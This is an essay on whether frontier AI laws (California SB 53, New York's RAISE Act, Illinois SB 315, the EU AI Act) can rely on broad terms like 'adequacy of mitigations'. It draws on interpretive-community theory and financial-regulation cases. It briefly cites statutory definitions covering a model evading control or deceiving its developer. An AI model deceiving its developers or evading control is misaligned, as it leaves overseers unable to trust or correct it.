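# Shared Interpretation as a Condition for Principles-Based Regulation of Frontier AI

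## Rules, principles and the laws that govern frontier AI

Principles-based regulation relies mainly on broad requirements, such as "take reasonable care", and leaves firms to decide much of what those requirements mean in practice. British financial regulators made the approach famous in the 2000s, and accountants have long had a version of it in the duty to give a "true and fair view" of a company's finances.

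The same approach now matters for artificial intelligence. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all enacted laws for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. At several important points, those laws use words like "adequacy", "material" and "reasonable" rather than numbers. A developer has to decide what such words require before it releases a model, and a state attorney general or a court may later decide differently.

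### One requirement, written three ways

The legal scholar Julia Black has studied what regulators gain and lose by using broad terms. *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2008) illustrates the choice of wording with a financial firm's duty to carry out its customers' orders in good time.

A regulator could write a bright-line rule, which depends on a single measurable fact. For example, the rule could require a firm to execute every order of under 10,000 securities "within one business day". Compliance is easy to check, but the rule forbids spreading a small order over several days, even when that would be better for the customer. A firm can also avoid the deadline by bundling orders until they pass 10,000 securities. Order size is also a poor guide to which customers need protecting.

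Or the regulator could write a principle, which lawyers also call a standard, such as one requiring the firm to give "due regard" to its customers' interests and "treat them fairly". This wording states the aim and is addressed directly to the people who run the firm. It also makes it hard for the firm to obey the letter of the principle while defeating its purpose, which Black calls "creative compliance". A firm may have to weigh many factors to meet the principle, even though its single condition looks simple. Whether the principle is certain depends on whether the firm and the regulator agree about what "fairly" means.

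Black's remaining version is a long conditional rule. It keeps the one-day deadline but applies it only "in the following circumstances", then defines "customer" and "order", restricts the kind of dealing it covers, and lists the cases in which a firm may work an order over a longer period. If the drafters pick the right conditions, this version fits real cases better than the bright-line rule and gives firms more guidance than the principle. But it takes more information to apply, and every list leaves gaps for firms to exploit. Because the bright-line rule and the conditional rule both specify the conduct required, people often call both detailed rules and contrast them with principles.

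A regulator can use a general principle to punish conduct that no detailed rule forbids, as a case against Citigroup shows. Five traders in the bank's London office developed a program that placed sell orders for government bonds on multiple European markets at once. They sold €12.9 billion of bonds within seconds, bought €3.8 billion back at lower prices, and disrupted several markets for days. No detailed rule forbade this, because the rule-writers had not imagined it. The Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator, relied on two of its eleven general principles, one about care and diligence and the other about responsible organisation and risk management. It fined the bank £4 million and made it give up £9.96 million in profits.

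The same openness can cause problems for a well-meaning firm. Black uses the term interpretive risk for the chance that a firm thinks a principle through and reaches an answer the regulator rejects. Firms facing that risk ask for more detail, and Black argues that principles will not survive if the regulator punishes every infraction, because firms will demand detailed rules that show where the boundaries lie. Black prefers a mixture, with principles at the top and detailed rules beneath them in particular areas, and the frontier AI laws also combine the two.

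### What the laws require

California was the first state to act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025. He had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law-firm briefing.

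The law uses numerical thresholds to set its scope. The statutory text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those with over $500 million in annual revenue. A "catastrophic risk" involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. But the definition covers only a "foreseeable and material risk" that the model will "materially contribute" to the harm, and the act doesn't define "foreseeable" or "material".

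Under the act's central duty, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, which sets out how the developer assesses severe risks and what it will do about them. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects. One is its capability thresholds, the levels of model ability at which a risk could become catastrophic and stronger safeguards may be necessary. Another is reviewing the "adequacy of mitigations as part of the decision to deploy a frontier model", though the act does not define adequacy.

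The act combines these broad terms with detailed rules. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The act also bans "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, but excuses a statement made in good faith that was "reasonable under the circumstances". Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue for them.

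New York amended its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act to bring it close to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 but objected in an accompanying memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amendments, which she signed on March 27, 2026, also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*).

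The amending bill, as printed by the New York State Senate (2026), requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject in its framework, whereas California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. But the bill repeats California's phrase about the adequacy of mitigations, which neither text defines. It does not contain the phrase "unreasonable risk", which the law firm Jones Walker included in its summary of the act's protections for employees.

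New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is a bright-line rule, but applying it requires judgment. The 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. Incidents include a model deceiving its developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Two developers could see the same behavior and disagree about whether the 72 hours had begun.

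New York has also given an office in its Department of Financial Services the power to make rules under the act, so officials there could narrow some of its broad terms. California's act contains no comparable general power. It requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates each year to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but these already depend on numbers.

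The New York act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and large developers must register with the state by that date. The state is only now assembling the staff who will apply the act. Its new AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). On November 17, Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

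Illinois requires annual independent audits under SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies these audits as the notable difference from the California and New York laws. The act takes effect at the start of 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin on January 1, 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer and must see unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. This outside auditor must be the first to apply two more broad terms, because the audit report has to state whether the developer has "substantially complied" and describe any "material deviations".

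Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act puts duties directly on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations falls into this category. Providers must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" and report serious incidents "without undue delay". These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, though providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission supervises these providers through its AI Office and, under the Act's timetable, gained the power to fine them on August 2, 2026.

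In July 2025 the Commission published a Code of Practice that supplies some of the detail, and providers may sign it to show compliance. The Code turns "without undue delay" into deadlines of two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. It also requires a signatory to decide whether a model's systemic risks are "acceptable", using criteria that the signatory itself defines.

| Law | Main duties apply from | Deadline for reporting incidents | Highest penalty | Who seeks or imposes it |
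|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | $1 million per violation | Attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney general |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027; frameworks and audits January 2028 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney general |
| EU AI Act (models with systemic risk) | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | European Commission |

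The three state laws now share so much of their wording that Davis Wright Tremaine describes them as a de facto national standard. But each state's attorney general and courts will apply that wording separately, and the acts do not require any state to follow another's interpretation.

Congress may yet displace all three. A bipartisan House draft in June 2026 would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would also override state laws, give the federal government power to block unsafe models, and place a "duty of care" on AI firms (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). A duty of care is among the broadest legal principles, so such a law would leave developers with more to interpret unless it came with detailed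 guidance.

### Commitments that developers write for themselves

SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 are framework laws, under which the state lists the subjects and the developer writes its own specific commitments on each one. Ordinarily the state writes the requirement and the firm works out how to meet it. All three acts make a developer liable to a penalty if it "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework".

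Suppose a developer's framework promises that it will not release a model that gives "significant help" to a novice trying to make a biological weapon unless its safeguards are "robust". Neither phrase comes from the statute, but both bind the developer, and if it releases such a model, the attorney general may have to argue in court about what the developer meant. A rival that set its threshold as a score on a particular test would have a quite different legal duty under the same act. The state acts also let either company change its framework without official approval, as long as it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

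What Black calls management-based regulation is a precedent of sorts. Under it, the regulator looks more at whether a firm's internal systems can deliver the right outcomes than at detailed compliance. Framework laws go further in one respect, since the firm's own document becomes a measure of whether it has broken the law, but they require less in another. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it reviews the adequacy of its mitigations and then do what it described, but does not expressly require the mitigations to be adequate. The legislature did declare that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but it did so in its findings and did not make this a duty. The EU's duty to "assess and mitigate", by contrast, binds a provider whatever commitments its framework contains.

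A developer that makes a precise commitment tells its staff what to do, but also makes it easy for the attorney general to prove a violation if they fail to do it. A loose commitment is safer for the company but leaves more room for dispute about what it requires. Critics have already alleged a breach of SB 53 in a dispute over what one developer's framework required.

### Who has to read the words

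Developers are the first to interpret phrases like "adequacy of mitigations". Their lawyers and safety staff have to turn them into thresholds, tests and decisions about whether to release a model, often under commercial pressure and with no ruling to guide them.

Evaluators, such as the research organisation METR and the UK AI Security Institute, are outside bodies that test a developer's models or review its safety claims. They need something they can measure. SB 53 refers to third parties assessing the "effectiveness" of mitigations, which is narrower than their adequacy. An evaluator could find that a filter stops 95% of dangerous requests without deciding whether 95% is enough. The Illinois auditors will find it harder to leave that question open, because they must reach a view on compliance. Neither evaluators nor auditors can impose penalties.

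That falls to enforcers, the official bodies that can find a breach and seek a penalty: attorneys general, the EU AI Office and the courts. They usually apply the phrase after the event and must answer yes or no. They may have little information to start with. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy group's critique, argues that enforcement in California will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. Illinois's audits should ease that problem, though not before 2028.

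A safety team, an outside tester and a state lawyer may therefore all have to apply the same few words to the same model. Do they interpret those words the same way, and does it matter if they do not?

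## What an interpretive community is

The idea of an interpretive community comes from literary criticism. In the 1970s the American critic Stanley Fish used it to explain why trained readers often agree about a poem whose words allow several readings, and why they sometimes argue over the same few lines for centuries. Black later used the term to explain how a vague legal requirement can be quite clear to the people who work with it.

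### Fish's readers

One of the old arguments is about who speaks the last line of Milton's sonnet on his blindness, "They also serve who only stand and wait." Readers can't tell whether it is the poet or a figure called Patience. Thomas Warton, who edited the poems in 1791, added quotation marks to settle the question. He admitted he had no authority for them, except that they seemed "absolutely necessary to the sense".

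Fish (1976), in *Interpreting the Variorum*, argues that all readers do something like this, usually without noticing. Someone who takes Milton's *Lycidas* for a pastoral looks for a lament and a consolation and finds them, while someone who takes it for an expression of fantasies and defences finds those instead. An interpretive community consists of people who share strategies for reading, which "exist prior to the act of reading". Its members agree about a text because they learned to approach it the same way. The agreement is never permanent, since people change communities and ways of reading fall out of favour.

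Fish told Scott Parker in *Stanley Fish* that a common interest is not enough to form an interpretive community, so *Star Wars* fans don't qualify. Members have been educated and initiated into a practice, and afterwards they no longer notice what they know. Students who walk into a classroom, for example, don't ask what the blackboard is for. Fish also denied that this makes every reading as good as any other. Members can call a reading right or wrong, and usually have to, but they have no neutral standard for judging between their community and a different one.

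Fish denied that a text has a meaning of its own for readers to find, which is further than most lawyers would go. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, whom Blatt (2001) quotes in *Interpretive Communities*, called the concept of an interpretive community "a sociological generalization" rather than a guide to interpretation. Such a generalization may be enough for regulation, because a firm wants to know how its supervisor will read the word "fairly", whether or not the word has a meaning of its own.

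### From Wittgenstein to Black

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein had raised a similar puzzle about rules. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), a teacher trains a pupil to continue a series by adding two. The pupil continues correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008 and 1,012, and thinks this is still following the same pattern. The teacher could explain "add two" with another rule, but the pupil could misread that too. Explanations eventually run out, and people then rely on a practice they have learned through training and correction.

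Saul Kripke read Wittgenstein as saying that only a community's agreement makes one way of continuing a rule right, but most Wittgenstein scholars reject that reading. A regulator needs only the weaker claim that a written rule can't settle all its own applications. In their textbook chapter *Regulatory Rules*, Yeung and Ranchordás (2024) likewise treat uncertainty of interpretation as inescapable. Wolcher (2015) applies Wittgenstein to the campaign for plain legal language, and distinguishes the unstated rules of a "language game", an activity in which words have their use, from the statements people make in it. Rewriting a statute in simpler words would not teach a newcomer those unstated rules.

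Black applied these ideas to regulation in stages. *Rules and Regulators* (Black, 1997), a study of rule-making in financial services, began with the nature of rules and how people interpret them. Black takes from Wittgenstein the idea that someone always has to judge how a rule applies. In *Managing Discretion*, Black (2001) concludes that rules are "shot through with discretion", so people still have to use judgment when they apply a longer rulebook.

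"Talking about Regulation" (1998) turned to the people who apply the rules. Regulators and firms work out together what a requirement means, so regulation is "co-produced", a term that *Critical Reflections on Regulation* (Black 2002) borrows from the sociologist Claus Offe. *Regulatory Conversations* (Black 2002) then studied regulatory conversations, the repeated exchanges in which regulators, firms and others settle what a requirement means in practice. It also ties language to power, because one group's way of talking can become the orthodoxy, and treats any settled meaning as open to challenge. Unlike Fish's readers, who bring shared habits to the text, Black's regulators and firms are still working theirs out, and the regulator can usually fine the firm.

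### What the term leaves out

For regulation, an interpretive community is a group whose shared training, purposes and practice lead its members to read a text in the same way. People can share a vocabulary without belonging to the same interpretive community. Blatt points out that "spirit" means one thing to a painter and another to a minister. Both use the word correctly, but they would read a rule about spirits differently.

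The political scientist Peter Haas used the term "epistemic community" for a network of experts who share causal beliefs, standards of evidence and a policy aim. Such experts can agree on the facts and still interpret the law differently. Two toxicologists might accept the same estimate of how many cancers a solvent will cause but disagree over whether the risk is "unreasonable".

Mutual trust is a separate condition from shared interpretation, and Black argues that principles-based regulation needs it too. A prosecutor and a defence lawyer may read a statute the same way but distrust each other, and a supervisor may trust a firm's good faith but reject its reading of a principle.

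Agreement on one case doesn't prove much either. Citigroup's bond trades angered European governments and led to several investigations. One critic might have objected to the disruption of the markets, another to the profit, and a third to the bank's weak controls. These critics would disagree about a trade that made a large profit without disrupting anything.

Three increasingly difficult tests show how much of an interpretation a group shares. The easiest is whether its members use the same terms. Developers can pass it by copying "adequacy of mitigations" from SB 53 into their safety frameworks, so an enforcer learns almost nothing from the result.

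A stricter test is whether members apply the same criteria. For example, under a duty to treat customers fairly when carrying out their orders, a firm and its supervisor pass if both consider the price the customer got, the length of any delay and what the firm told the customer, and give each factor about the same weight.

The hardest test is whether members, judging separately, reach the same verdict on new cases. Shared criteria can't guarantee this, because people have to interpret the criteria too. In Wittgenstein's example, a pupil told to keep adding 2 agrees with the teacher up to 1,000, then writes 1,004. Firms also care most about new cases, because they need to know how a regulator will treat a product that nobody has sold before. A group can pass this test and still be wrong if all its members make the same mistake.

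### London's junior stock market

Black's example of an interpretive community is the Alternative Investment Market (AIM), the London Stock Exchange's junior market. Many of its rules are principles. A company that joins must appoint a nominated adviser, or Nomad, and keep one for as long as it stays on the market. The Nomad guides the company on what the rules mean, for instance on whether its corporate governance is "appropriate". Nomads, companies and the exchange dealt with one another constantly, and over time they developed common views about proper conduct and spoke of themselves as the "AIM community".

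One of these shared readings concerned what proportion of its shares a company had to make available when it joined AIM. The rules did not specify a figure, but people in the market knew the exchange's rule of thumb that at least 10% had to go to the public. A newcomer could not have learned this from the rulebook, so insiders were in effect using an unwritten bright-line rule. Black argues that where this happens, principles-based regulation exists only on paper.

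Outsiders who did not share these understandings then came in, and the exchange had to write some of the understandings down when it restated its rules in 2007. According to Black, the network of advisers, companies and officials survived more or less intact. This fits the point that *Who's Afraid Of The Big Bad Fish?* (Morss, 2003) draws from Fish's later work, that outsiders can trigger a change in a profession's practice, or at least a debate about one, but can't reform the practice themselves.

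AIM seems to pass the first two tests. Black describes no exercise in which Nomads separately judged unfamiliar cases, so how AIM would do on the third is unknown, except on points settled by a number, such as the 10% figure.

A community can also agree on a standard that is too low. In March 2007 a newswire quoted Roel Campos, a member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, comparing AIM to a casino because 30% of the companies that joined were "gone in a year". Campos later said the remark had been taken out of context, and the exchange replied that he had misunderstood its principles-based approach. Whoever was right, agreement within the market was not enough to rebut the criticism. The legal scholar Andrew Goldsmith, whose critique Morss discusses, objects more generally that Fish's interpretive community is a "prison-house" because it leaves members no room to criticise their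 own norms.

### How communities fracture

A shared reading can break down when outsiders arrive, but also when a regulator's staff develop a precise reading of their own and fail to pass it on. Black says they might do this because a fixed interpretation saves them from thinking through every case afresh and helps them treat firms consistently, or because they have made a deliberate policy choice but never put it in the rules. AIM's members knew the exchange's figure, but in a looser network firms may keep following the published words while officials apply something narrower.

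People inside one firm may disagree too. Gray and Silbey, in *Governing Inside the Organization*, studied safety practices at several sites and found that staff saw the regulator as an ally, a threat or an obstacle, depending on their expertise, their authority and how continuous their dealings with the regulator were. A compliance officer who talks to the regulator every week could therefore read a safety rule differently from a technician who rarely meets an inspector.

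Black sees a more fundamental divide between lawyers and regulators. Lawyers learn canons of interpretation that courts have built up over centuries. Common-law lawyers have traditionally interpreted contracts literally, without considering the consequences. Regulators ask what a rule is for and what would follow from each reading of it. They don't always feel bound by their earlier decisions. They may also bring a case partly to send a message to the whole industry, whereas a lawyer expects a case to settle a dispute between two parties.

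The field studies that Black reviews in *Managing Discretion* show how far officials can depart from a rule's wording. Some inspectors treated conduct that met the letter of a rule as unacceptable because they thought the firm could do more. Inspectors also accepted breaches that served the rule's purpose and overlooked occasional lapses by firms with good overall records. Most of this research followed environmental and health-and-safety inspectors, and Black warns against applying its findings to every kind of agency. Agencies also differ in how they enforce rules. John Braithwaite and two colleagues examined 101 Australian agencies in the 1980s and identified seven enforcement styles.

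Black acknowledges that the contrast between lawyers and regulators is a deliberate simplification. Many regulators are lawyers, and law firms have built lucrative businesses on predicting what regulators will do. Some of the lawyers' hostility to principles is also political. Black suspects they would object less if courts enforced the principles, although regulators and senior managers would then object more.

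Courts will enforce SB 53, because California's attorney general has to sue to penalise a firm. In Britain, the Financial Services Authority could penalise firms itself, and courts played a minimal part. Lawyers' habits of reading therefore have more influence over SB 53 than they had over the British principles.

Blatt argues that judges read a statute differently depending on which interpretive community they regard as responsible for the issue, whether specialists in government agencies, elected politicians or the general public. A judge who considers "adequacy of mitigations" a technical matter might look to how specialists use the phrase. Another might ask what an ordinary citizen would expect of a company whose product could help someone make a weapon.

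### Fish against Fiss

In 1982 the Yale law professor Owen Fiss argued that something must constrain judges when they interpret the law. He feared that law would otherwise slide into nihilism, with each judge free to find whatever meaning suited him. He found the constraint in "disciplining rules", which specify which considerations are relevant and how much weight to give them. Fish (2022), in *The Theory Debates of the 1980s*, lists several of them. A judge must stay independent of the parties, listen to grievances he would rather not hear, take responsibility for the decision and justify it in terms that apply universally. Fiss also gave the community a role, since he thought that judges and lawyers together recognise these rules as binding.

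Fish replied that nobody who needed such reminders could be a judge. Training has already taught judges to behave this way, so the rules only describe what they do. Fish's *The Uses of Theory* (1987) compares this to a baseball announcer describing players as if they were consulting formal principles in the middle of a play. Fish also raised an objection close to Wittgenstein's, that a disciplining rule is itself a text, so judges have to interpret it before it can constrain them.

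Fiss answered that Fish had left out reflection, the moments when people step back from a task and consider the whole enterprise. Fish accepted that judges reflect but said they do so as judges, using the concepts of their own practice.

The dispute affects how far a regulator can rely on written guidance. If Fiss is right, an agency can publish the relevant factors and their weights and expect someone outside the field to apply them. On Fish's view, written directions "will only be directions to those who already have the interpretive strategies", so the agency would need to make sure that the people applying the guidance had learned the practice.

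But Fish is describing members of "a well-developed practice", and judging is one of the oldest such practices. Nobody has yet had comparable training in deciding whether a frontier developer's mitigations are adequate, so even on Fish's account, the officials who apply the new laws have few settled habits to constrain them. Written criteria will help these officials more than they would help an experienced judge, even if the officials disagree at first about what the criteria mean.

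Written criteria have another advantage in court. Fish admits that members of a community can't prove their membership to a third party, and that the only evidence is a "nod of recognition" from another member. A judge in an enforcement case is such a third party. Before the written clarification, an AIM adviser could have told a court that everyone in the market knew about the 10% figure, but would have needed witnesses to prove it. Afterwards, the adviser could show the judge the clarification.

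## Does certainty depend on shared reading or on precise wording?

Black argues that a requirement is certain to the extent that the firm, the regulator and any tribunal that may rule on it share an understanding of what it means and how it applies. Fairly precise wording can help them reach that understanding, but it can't replace it. Lawyers often complain that principles leave firms guessing and that precise rules would make their obligations clear, but on Black's account such rules can't provide certainty without a shared understanding.

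A stronger argument builds on this view and makes shared interpretation a precondition for regulating by principle at all:

1. A firm can follow a principle only if it can predict how officials will apply it.
2. The words of the principle do not allow that prediction.
3. A shared understanding among the firm, the regulator and the tribunal does allow it.
4. So a principle fails as regulation where they lack that understanding.

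The claim about prediction is too strong. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes imagined a "bad man" who looks to the law only to learn what penalties he faces. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin, in *Inducing Moral Deliberation*, objects to judging law by how well it meets his need to predict those penalties. A broker can try to treat a customer fairly without asking how the regulator would see it, just as a driver can try to drive safely without guessing what the nearest police officer thinks.

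Predicting how the rules will be enforced matters more when a firm wants to act near the limit of what they allow, or when the safe course is expensive. A board deciding whether to hold back a finished AI model for three more months of testing will want to know if the attorney general would accept less testing.

### What precise wording can do

Wittgenstein's example of the pupil shows that words never settle every application of a rule. Black thinks adding words still helps, up to a point. Past that point, each added condition creates new gaps and more chances for provisions to contradict each other, so a firm becomes less sure what the rules require.

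New Zealand's building codes became so complex that inspectors had to choose which provisions to enforce, and enforcement became inconsistent, according to Decker (2018) in *Goals-Based and Rules-Based Approaches to Regulation*, a review for the British government. The detailed codes were therefore unpredictable, but the broad performance requirements that replaced them did not protect homeowners. Builders used the freedom to adopt cheap methods whose durability was largely unknown, which led to a scandal over leaky buildings.

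The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite turned the point about precision into a general theory in *Rules and Principles* (2002). He expects detailed rules to give more certainty when an activity is simple and stable and little money is at stake, and principles to give more when it is complex, changing and lucrative, because well-advised firms can exploit the gaps between rules. He expects certainty to improve further if binding principles take precedence over non-binding rules, and further still if regulators and firms keep discussing what both mean. The theory rests partly on measurements of how nursing-home inspectors apply broad terms.

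In a passage Decker quotes, Braithwaite argues that a hotel chain will get tasteful rooms through "stories and concrete examples of abominable and impeccable taste" rather than a rulebook about décor. Managers who have heard enough of these stories can judge a lamp that no rule mentions. Frontier AI closely fits Braithwaite's description of a complex, changing and lucrative activity, but his hotel managers also have an employer who can correct them every week.

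Louis Kaplow, an economist and legal scholar, gives wording a larger role in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). He distinguishes rules from standards by when someone works out what the law requires. Rules are expensive to write because the lawmaker does this before anyone acts. A standard leaves each firm to work it out in advance, and a court may have to do so again afterwards, which makes standards expensive to apply.

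The choice then depends heavily on how often the question comes up. Suppose a rule costs *D* more to write than a standard but saves firms and courts *s* per case. Over *n* cases, the rule is cheaper when *n* × *s* exceeds *D*. If the rule costs an extra $2 million and saves $50,000 per case, it pays for itself after 40 cases. Kaplow also recognises that lawmakers may be unable to write the rule at all. For example, they can't specify how to dispose of every hazardous substance, because they can't foresee every hazard.

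Kaplow and Braithwaite would both favour standards for many of the hard questions, because only a few companies release frontier models, the models differ, and last year's test may be useless this year. They differ over how a standard becomes predictable. On Kaplow's account, a firm can buy legal advice or wait for a court to rule, after which the standard works much like a rule. Braithwaite relies on continuing contact between the people who apply the standard.

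Kaplow's account also exposes a weakness in the claim that words alone allow no prediction. A developer can predict quite well what SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline requires without years of meetings with officials. That prediction still relies on a shared way of counting days, but nearly everyone already understands it, whereas specialists would have to develop a shared understanding of "adequacy of mitigations."

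### Who has to agree

Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) spent years trying to build a common reading of one principle, the duty to treat customers fairly. It set six outcomes for firms, published examples of good and poor practice, and required firms to use mystery shoppers to check on their own sales teams.

Firms and officials both accepted the word "suitable" but still disagreed about how to test for it. Black (2010) recounts in *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation* that firms offered customer satisfaction surveys as evidence that they had sold suitable products. The FSA answered that customers could not assess such opaque products and might be satisfied with an unsuitable one.

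Principles are supposed to make it plain to firms what the regulator wants, but FSA officials elaborated on fairness in so many speeches and policy papers that firms feared they had missed something. Compliance staff and lawyers searched each new speech for hints of a change. Black calls this the communicative paradox. The deeper cause is that lawyers and regulators interpret the same words by different methods, so a lawyer may learn very little from an explanation that satisfies a supervisor.

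A tribunal may disagree with an interpretation that a firm and its regulator share. Black noted early signs that the tribunal hearing appeals from the FSA would expect the regulator to have told firms fairly precisely what conduct it required, even where no detailed rule existed. The same problem could arise in California, where a developer could discuss its safeguards with the attorney general's staff for a year and then face a judge who had heard none of those discussions.

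### The "Dr Evil" trades

Citigroup's bond trades of August 2, 2004, known as the "Dr Evil" trades, are a hard case for the view that a principle needs a shared meaning in advance. Most of the selling took place on MTS, an electronic market for government bonds. Citigroup sold €11.3 billion of bonds there in 18 seconds and waited about an hour before buying some back, according to GlobalCapital's *FSA sends confusing signal with £14m Citigroup fine*.

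The Financial Services Authority's *Final Notice* (2005) followed almost eleven months later. The Irish Times' *Citigroup fined €21m over bond trade* reported that the fine and the forfeited profits together made the second-largest penalty the FSA had ever imposed. The regulator criticised the bank for planning and carrying out the strategy "without having due regard to the risks and likely consequences of its action".

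The FSA's statements suggest that it and Citigroup did not share an understanding, before the trades, that "due skill, care and diligence" ruled them out. When the FSA was new, its chair and chief executive reassured firms that it would not take enforcement action for breach of a principle alone. It later changed its position, and by Black's count, cases resting only on principles rose from 30% of its enforcement actions in 2006–07 to 44% the following year. The Citigroup case was an early and prominent example of the change.

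Some other bond traders were furious at losing money and some condemned the trade on principle, but GlobalCapital found that "a large group envied it". A trader can envy a profit and still think the bank broke the rules to get it, but a profession that agreed the trade was improper would probably have admired it less.

Some evidence points the other way. MTS complained in May 2005, before the FSA announced its penalty, that Citigroup had broken the market's own regulations. Mondo Visione's *MTS Wise Men Committee (Appeals Board, Collegio Di Probiviri)* (2005) records that the MTS appeals board agreed that October, finding a breach of a clause on participants' conduct. So the statement that Citigroup broke no rule is true only of detailed rules. The FSA and the MTS board, applying different texts, both found that the same trades fell below a general standard of conduct, although the board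 ruled after the FSA's decision was public.

The finance professor Jayanth Varma (2005) argued in *FSA order on Citigroup misguided* that the order was wrong and might tempt other regulators to punish large trades. In the blunter *FSA Fine on Citigroup is total nonsense*, he accused the regulator of choosing principles because it lacked either the evidence or the courage to allege market manipulation. This overstates how easy the FSA's task was, since its handbook required it to show that a firm was at fault in some way. But fault in planning a trade is easier to show than manipulation, so Varma had identified a real advantage of using the principles.

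Black treats the case as a success for principles because the rule-makers had not foreseen the strategy. But if nobody had imagined it, nobody could have agreed about it beforehand. At most, banks and officials shared a general sense that a dealer should consider what an enormous order will do to a market. That may have been enough to make the penalty fair, but not enough for Citigroup's lawyers to predict it with any confidence.

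Regulators have since added detail while keeping the principle. In 2024 Citigroup paid another penalty, £33.9 million, under the *Final Notice* (2024) of the Prudential Regulation Authority, which now supervises large British banks. The regulator again relied on a duty of "due skill, care and diligence", but it also cited a rule written specifically for algorithmic trading. That rule requires "effective" systems and risk controls, so a bank knows which systems to examine but must still judge how good they need to be.

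### Interpretive risk

A firm in Citigroup's position faces interpretive risk because the regulator may reject its reading of a principle. Black defines a wrong interpretation as one that the final arbiter, whether a regulator, tribunal or court, does not accept. A firm can therefore reason carefully, follow the practice of its whole industry and still be wrong.

The risk depends on both the chance of a wrong interpretation and what it would cost. Suppose a developer sees a 30% chance that an enforcer will reject its reading. California's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, so the expected fine is at most $300,000, which is unlikely to make a company with $500 million in revenue delay a release. Under the EU AI Act, the maximum is at least €15 million, so the expected fine could be €4.5 million or more. Bad publicity could cost more than either fine.

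Regulators can issue guidance to make misinterpretation less likely. They can also reduce its consequences, for example by excusing a firm that took proper care. The FSA did some of both when it began to "confirm" guidance written by industry bodies. A firm could use this guidance as a defence against enforcement, but the FSA promised not to use it against firms that did something else. SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith also limits the consequences of a mistake.

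Firms that still face a large risk often stay well inside the boundary, because a little extra caution may remove most of the danger of a penalty. They also copy each other. Black reports anecdotal evidence of an "arms race" among financial institutions to buy the latest systems for treating customers fairly, many of them from the same consultants. As a result, firms can end up behaving alike under a principle that was meant to encourage variety. Consultants warned that a firm unwilling to take much compliance risk could end up with an internal manual longer than the FSA's rulebook, which ran to several thousand pages.

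Firms can also ask for detailed rules. A rule moves the hard judgment from the firm to the regulator, and a firm that followed it can point to its compliance if something goes wrong. Firms may particularly want that protection because officials judge the case afterwards, knowing how it turned out. Decker notes that hindsight can make a reasonable decision look unreasonable. After a serious AI incident, an enforcer would find it hard to judge the developer's safeguards without thinking about the harm they had failed to prevent.

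But uncertainty doesn't always make firms careful. Psychologists find that people tend to interpret information in their own favour, so a firm may be overconfident that it complies, as Decker also points out. Once a compliance department manages interpretive risk like any other business risk, breaking the principle becomes an option. Black worries that its staff will stop asking whether something is right and ask instead whether the firm can get away with it.

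### How standards harden into rules

Principles may also become more precise without anyone rewriting them. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argues that officials make standards more precise and rules more flexible as they use them. An official who has decided twenty similar cases develops a rule of thumb to avoid starting from nothing with the next one, while an official with a rigid rule finds reasons for exceptions. Over time, standards and rules start to resemble each other.

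The US Supreme Court's standard, for example, was that punitive damages, which punish a defendant beyond compensating the victim, must not be "excessive". By 2003, as Shiffrin recounts, the Court had added that they should typically be no more than four times the actual damages, and should exceed nine times only in exceptional circumstances. A company's lawyers could use these numbers to calculate its potential liability.

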